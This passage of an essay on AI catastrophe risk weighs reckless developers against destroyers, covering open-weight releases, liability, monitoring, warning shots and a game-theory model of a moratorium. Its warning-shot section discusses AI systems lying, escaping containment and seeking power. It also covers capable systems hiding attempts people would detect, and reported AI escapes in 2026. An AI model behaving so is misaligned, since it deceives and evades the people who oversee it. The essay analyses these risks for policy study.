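The evidence that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons is also mixed so far. The most direct test is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial suggests that practical laboratory skill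 was still an obstacle in 2025, but the result may already be out of date, because an open-weight model had overtaken GPT-5 by April 2026.

### A reckless release can arm destroyers

People who want to cause harm but can't afford to train a dangerous model can still obtain one if a developer publishes its weights, even if the developer intends no harm. Anyone can then download the model, and nobody can recall the copies, which is why AISI says that such a release creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Removing a safeguard takes much less skill than training a model.

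How the balance shifts depends on how many people can run the model. The table below reuses the earlier case of a shared flaw, with a 10% chance that every reckless use of the model causes a catastrophe and a 90% chance that none does. In this example, 30% of users are reckless, and each destroyer has an independent 50% chance of success. The numbers are again only illustrative.

| People able to run the model | Risk from reckless users | Risk from destroyers, if one in a million | Risk from destroyers, if one in a billion |
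|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 million | 10% | 39% | 0.05% |
| 100 million | 10% | More than 99.9% | 5% |

At the higher rate, destroyers become the greater danger once about 210,000 people can run the model, compared with about 210 million at the lower rate. If destroyers succeeded only 1% of the time, because laboratory work remained difficult or defences were good, both numbers would be 50 times as high. If people trained their own systems, each with its own flaws, the risk from reckless users would also grow with their number. A hundred people would raise that risk to 95%, so destroyers would add little to the total.

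Both those who release the model and the destroyer who uses it contribute to the resulting catastrophe. The destroyer would have had no weapon without the release, and a well-aligned model might have done no harm if no destroyer had used it. ChaosGPT also ran on a model that its developer had released for ordinary use. Preventing the release would stop both reckless users and destroyers.

Publishing weights is not always reckless. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can adapt open models to their own needs and collaborate on them more easily. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems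 that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Whether it is reasonable to release a model probably depends on whether the model is good at hacking or at biology. Defenders can use an AI to find a software flaw and then distribute a repair within days. Sotos argues that biology favours attackers, because a microbe can spread widely before anyone develops and distributes a countermeasure, and because a defender has to prepare for every possible disease. A release that was reasonable for a model good at hacking could be reckless for one equally good at biology. The White House's voluntary framework includes reviews of some closed models' hacking ability, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open models.

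## Are reckless developers easier to stop than people who want destruction?

Among the companies that can build the most advanced AI, reckless actors are probably far more common than destroyers. They could still be the smaller problem if most of them would stop when given a good reason. A reckless developer wants to stay alive, rich and out of prison, while a destroyer has already accepted losing all of that.

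### Punishment

Bostrom thinks it makes sense to deter attackers by raising their chance of getting caught. But he argues that this would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology, even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. The arrest would come too late, and the threat of arrest means little to someone willing to die.

Reckless developers are easier to stop partly by definition, since the apocalyptic residual excludes anyone whom prison would deter. People with some of the motives on Bostrom's list also seem easier to deter than others. For example, an extortionist who expects to go to prison before he can spend the money has little reason to start.

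Reckless developers have more to lose than people who want destruction, but the law is least able to punish them for the worst outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent points out that developers could gain trillions of dollars by automating the economy, and that nobody could hold them liable if the same AI caused human extinction. Liability is also a weak deterrent when a catastrophe would leave survivors, because the damage could far exceed what a company can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion killed 15% of humanity, selling the whole company would raise roughly $800 for each death.

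A penalty for deploying the system, whether or not it does any harm, avoids this problem because it can deter overconfident and careless developers who don't expect a catastrophe. Under the decision rule described earlier, a developer who considers a catastrophe nine times as bad as success is good will deploy at any estimated risk below 10%. If deploying without permission also brought a guaranteed fine equal to half the gain, the limit would fall to 5%. A fine larger than the gain would stop even a developer who saw no risk.

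Liability can also make developers more careless by giving them a reason not to monitor their AI closely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that rigorous monitoring produces the evidence regulators need to hold a company responsible, while a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance.

### Evidence

People who don't want a catastrophe can change their minds about how likely it is. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini explains why he worries about AI when he did not five years earlier. He wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic, so his new opinion did not end his work for frontier developers. He may do more good inside a company than outside it, but a change of mind reduces the risk only if it affects what someone builds or deploys.

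According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, Amodei has also said that much more significant action may eventually be justified, depending on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Someone who wants destruction would have no reason to set such a condition. But developers who wait until the danger is imminent may have little time left to act on the evidence.

Evidence of danger probably works best on overconfident developers, because it can correct their mistake. Careless developers may never read it, and it will stop gamblers only if it raises their estimate of the risk above the level they are willing to accept.

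Evidence of danger that deters developers may also attract destroyers. Proof that a certain open-weight model could help kill millions of people would persuade most developers not to release anything like it, but destroyers would also learn which model to download. Evidence of misalignment is safer to publish. Proof that a training method produces deceptive systems gives a careful developer a reason to abandon the method without giving a terrorist a dependable weapon.

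### Finding them

Governments can easily find out who is building frontier AI because it is so expensive, but almost anyone could be planning destruction. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what it might take to find such people in time. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems check the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers can send a police unit or a drone. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person each year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global GDP. Monitoring the 11 companies at or near the frontier would cost far less, and most people would never notice it.

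*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares self-driving cars with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Identifiable companies run self-driving cars and face pressure from regulators and the public. Uber suspended its tests within nine days after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Deepfakes come mostly from anonymous users, and new tools for making them have not led to comparable restraint. The statistical evidence on self-driving cars is weak, however. Measured risk fell after the American road safety agency published its first policy on them in 2016 and rose after the second in 2017, but neither change was clearly different from chance.

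How easy developers are to find depends more on whether they are large companies or anonymous individuals than on whether they are reckless or destructive. Anonymous people who make deepfakes, for example, can be hard to find even though most of them don't want to destroy civilization. Reckless developers will be harder to find if their work becomes cheap. Even now, outsiders can see a data centre without knowing what its owner is running inside.

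### A legal and admired business

Reckless developers have much more public approval than people who want destruction. Nearly everyone condemns mass murder. The police can arrest people for planning it, neighbours will report them, and no politician will defend them. Building advanced AI, by contrast, is legal, profitable and, in many places, prestigious.

Developers also have powerful supporters. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", though he added that it had some bad elements and required care. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Unlike people who want destruction, developers have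 lobbyists who can oppose such proposals. Another expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considers companies that undermine regulation far more responsible for the harm that follows.

Many voters are less enthusiastic than the president. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That is a clear majority, but opposition to destroying a city is nearly unanimous. This position may also be hard to turn into a rule, because people disagree about which systems count as superintelligence and what would show that one is safe.

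Almost every AI developer could sincerely support a law against reckless deployment and assume it was meant for someone else, whereas a murderer knows that the law against murder applies to him. Overconfident and careless developers don't think their own system is dangerous, and some gamblers think they are protecting the world from a worse company. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in a November essay that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. Four months earlier, reviewers had given Meta an F for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The essay may be a sign that Meta will change course, but it also shows that someone can describe the danger well while helping to run a company that is poorly prepared for it.

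A rule that relies on developers to recognise their own recklessness would therefore miss most reckless developers, so someone else has to judge whether the system is safe enough.

### Would an early failure be enough?

A warning shot is an early, limited failure that reveals a greater danger. Carlsmith applies the term to cases in which AI systems seek power in unintended ways while they are still weak enough for people to notice and correct them. The systems might lie, break out of a closed environment or get resources without permission. He doesn't count simpler faults, such as a chatbot giving false information.

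The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually, people should notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic and have time to work on solutions. He hoped that they wouldn't "plough ahead creating systems that keep failing in this horrible, confusing way". The argument depends on developers wanting to avoid catastrophe, which gives them a reason to stop when they see a system fail dangerously. Someone who wants destruction has a reason to try again with a better plan after a failed attack.

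Carlsmith agrees that warning shots should worry people, and he would prefer them to come early, when failures are easier to control. But he thinks it is too optimistic to rely on them. People may notice a problem without being able to solve it, or they may correct a system's behaviour without changing its objectives. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings even if they are no safer, because they can better predict which attempts people would detect. The period of obvious misbehaviour could be very short, since a system may need much the same understanding to seek power as to avoid getting caught.

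His remaining reason is that some developers would carry on anyway, because they think the risk is lower or are willing to take more of it. He returns to his comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, yet emissions remain a problem. He admits that an AI disaster could be more sudden and easier to trace to a company, and that a company can recall a product quickly.

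Some people expect users to be more careful than developers. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that safety concerns will delay the use of advanced AI, perhaps for decades. Such a delay would leave developers with less to gain from rushing. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this prediction and expects people to adopt advanced AI much faster.

Small incidents have sometimes changed policy. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) cites the backlash against discriminatory algorithms in the British visa system. Such cases were much easier to deal with than superintelligence, because the harm was visible, the remedy was clear and few powerful people stood to lose much money.

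*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a forum post from 2026, lists the conditions an event would have to meet to produce an effective response. It must happen early enough, suddenly enough and with enough emotional force to change people's minds. It must also surprise people, and they must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. A workable policy should also be ready. According to the post, it is quite plausible that no event will meet all these conditions.

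A pandemic created with the help of AI would be horrifying, but investigators might never prove AI's role, and governments might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. A cyberattack would probably be easier to link to AI. In 2021 criminals held Colonial Pipeline's billing systems for ransom, and the resulting fuel shortages alarmed Americans far more than technically superior attacks on Ukraine's power grid had. But companies could present AI as the best defence against cyberattacks too.

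These examples are mostly about people misusing AI. The post leaves AI escapes from human control to future research, although such an escape would be the most direct warning to a reckless developer. The escapes of 2026 partly tested whether such a warning would stop developers. They led two companies to pause for weeks but did not stop the industry.

Repeated warnings may also lose their effect. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* predicts that slightly better AI escape attempts will stop being news well before one succeeds. Elmore (2025) argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* that a disaster is a warning only to people who already understand what it means. An escaped agent may look like any other software fault to someone who has never heard of misalignment.

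*Warning shots*, another post from 2026, is more hopeful. It argues that politicians could often wait for a disaster before regulating other industries because their own lives were not at risk, but that they may act on AI before a disaster once they understand that a single incident could kill them too. The post compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. But the United States responded to that knowledge by building the bomb as fast as it could, and it and the Soviet Union later had about 70,000 warheads between them. Leaders who fear for their own safety can therefore speed up development as well as stop it. A commenter on the post also doubts that logic will persuade most people, and suggests that vivid fictional scenarios might have some of the same effect as a real disaster.

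### Could self-interest produce a moratorium?

States could also stop developing superintelligence for selfish reasons, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Many critics call a moratorium unrealistic because a country that stopped would lose to one that didn't. The paper uses game theory to show that whether they are right depends on how bad the countries think losing control of the AI would be.

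In this model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of losing control of the AI, which harms both states equally. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still win. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and the harm from losing control can be much larger on the same scale.

The thresholds in this table come from the paper's formulas. A threshold of 5 means that a state will pause once it considers losing control at least five times as bad as winning is good.

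| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but with twice as much uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, but the loser gets 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| A leader with a 90% chance of winning if both pause, winner takes everything | Always | 1.0 |
| That leader's rival | 3.7 | 16.8 |

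In the first row, both states race if the cost is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too, so diplomacy could decide the outcome.

A moratorium can also fail because one state is well ahead. If the cost is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader in the table pauses and its rival races, since racing raises the rival's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. In this outcome, which the paper calls "Subversion", the more careful state reduces the risk it poses but gives a less careful state an opportunity.

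The model seems encouraging because most people would probably say that losing civilization is more than nine times as bad as winning a race is good, but it assumes that both states know the risk. Suppose two equal rivals wrongly believed that racing carried only a 1% risk, and that it still gave them the same advantage in speed. By the same formula, each would join a mutual pause only if it considered losing control about 38 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 1.6 times. Overconfidence could therefore prevent an agreement that would benefit both sides. Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs among their model's omissions. They derive the 15% from surveys of researchers about advanced AI in general, so it is only a rough estimate of the risk from a race.

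The model also assumes that a state can pause and still win, and that the loser will not go on to build its own superintelligence. If a pausing state had no chance against a racing one, pausing alone would leave the risk unchanged and would not be worthwhile, however great the harm at stake. This explains why Tan's model, described earlier, is more pessimistic about competitors who are certain that their rivals will deploy. If the loser did build its own superintelligence, even a careful state's victory would not help much.

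Real states are less unified than the model's two players. A president, for example, may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term survival. More states may also become able to compete, and Roussel and colleagues expect this would make a moratorium harder to sustain. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though neither fact makes the algebra wrong.

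Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when 28 countries signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI and several founded safety institutes. More recent events are less promising. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks and to warn each other about AI incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the agreement restrains neither country and has no means of verification or enforcement. Such talks might build the trust that equal rivals need, but they would do little about a follower that expects to gain from cheating.

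### The average developer and the last one

Changing people's preferences helps more when fewer people can act. Bostrom considers it nearly hopeless against a large apocalyptic residual, but useful where only a few powerful states have the technology. With the worst technologies, one willing person is enough to cause a catastrophe, so changing minds would prevent nothing unless it left no one willing. He finds it difficult to imagine anything short of re-engineering human nature that would reduce their number enough.

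Reckless people would also become hard to persuade if millions of them could act. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their yearly income but would devastate civilization if half the world's population took it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might tempt that many. If people became altruistic enough to resist savings of up to 2%, this would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1% and 2%. Using a slightly dangerous AI system could become a similar temptation, and each user's contribution to the danger would be tiny.

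With few developers, the important factor is the chance that one reckless deployment ends in catastrophe. The table shows the total risk in the earlier example of ten independent developers if that chance is 10% or 90%.

| Chance that each developer is reckless | Total risk if 10% of reckless deployments are catastrophic | Total risk if 90% are |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 96% |
| 15% | 14% | 77% |
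| 3% | 3% | 24% |

If most reckless deployments do no lasting harm, lowering the average level of recklessness reduces the risk almost in proportion. Better evidence, more careful habits and a few changes of mind then help a lot, even if some developers ignore them. If nearly every reckless deployment is catastrophic, the industry can become ten times more careful and still face a 24% risk, so safety requires stopping every reckless developer. This is also necessary if the other developers' restraint gives the remaining one more time, customers or talented staff, because it may then build the dangerous system they refused to build.

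Developers who respond to evidence will tend to stop first, so those who continue will increasingly be people who don't believe the evidence or don't care about it. The last reckless developer may therefore be almost as hard to persuade as someone who wants destruction. A government could still close the developer's company if it understood the danger and was willing to act against a profitable and popular business. But it would first have to find a developer who needed only a downloaded model and a few rented computers.
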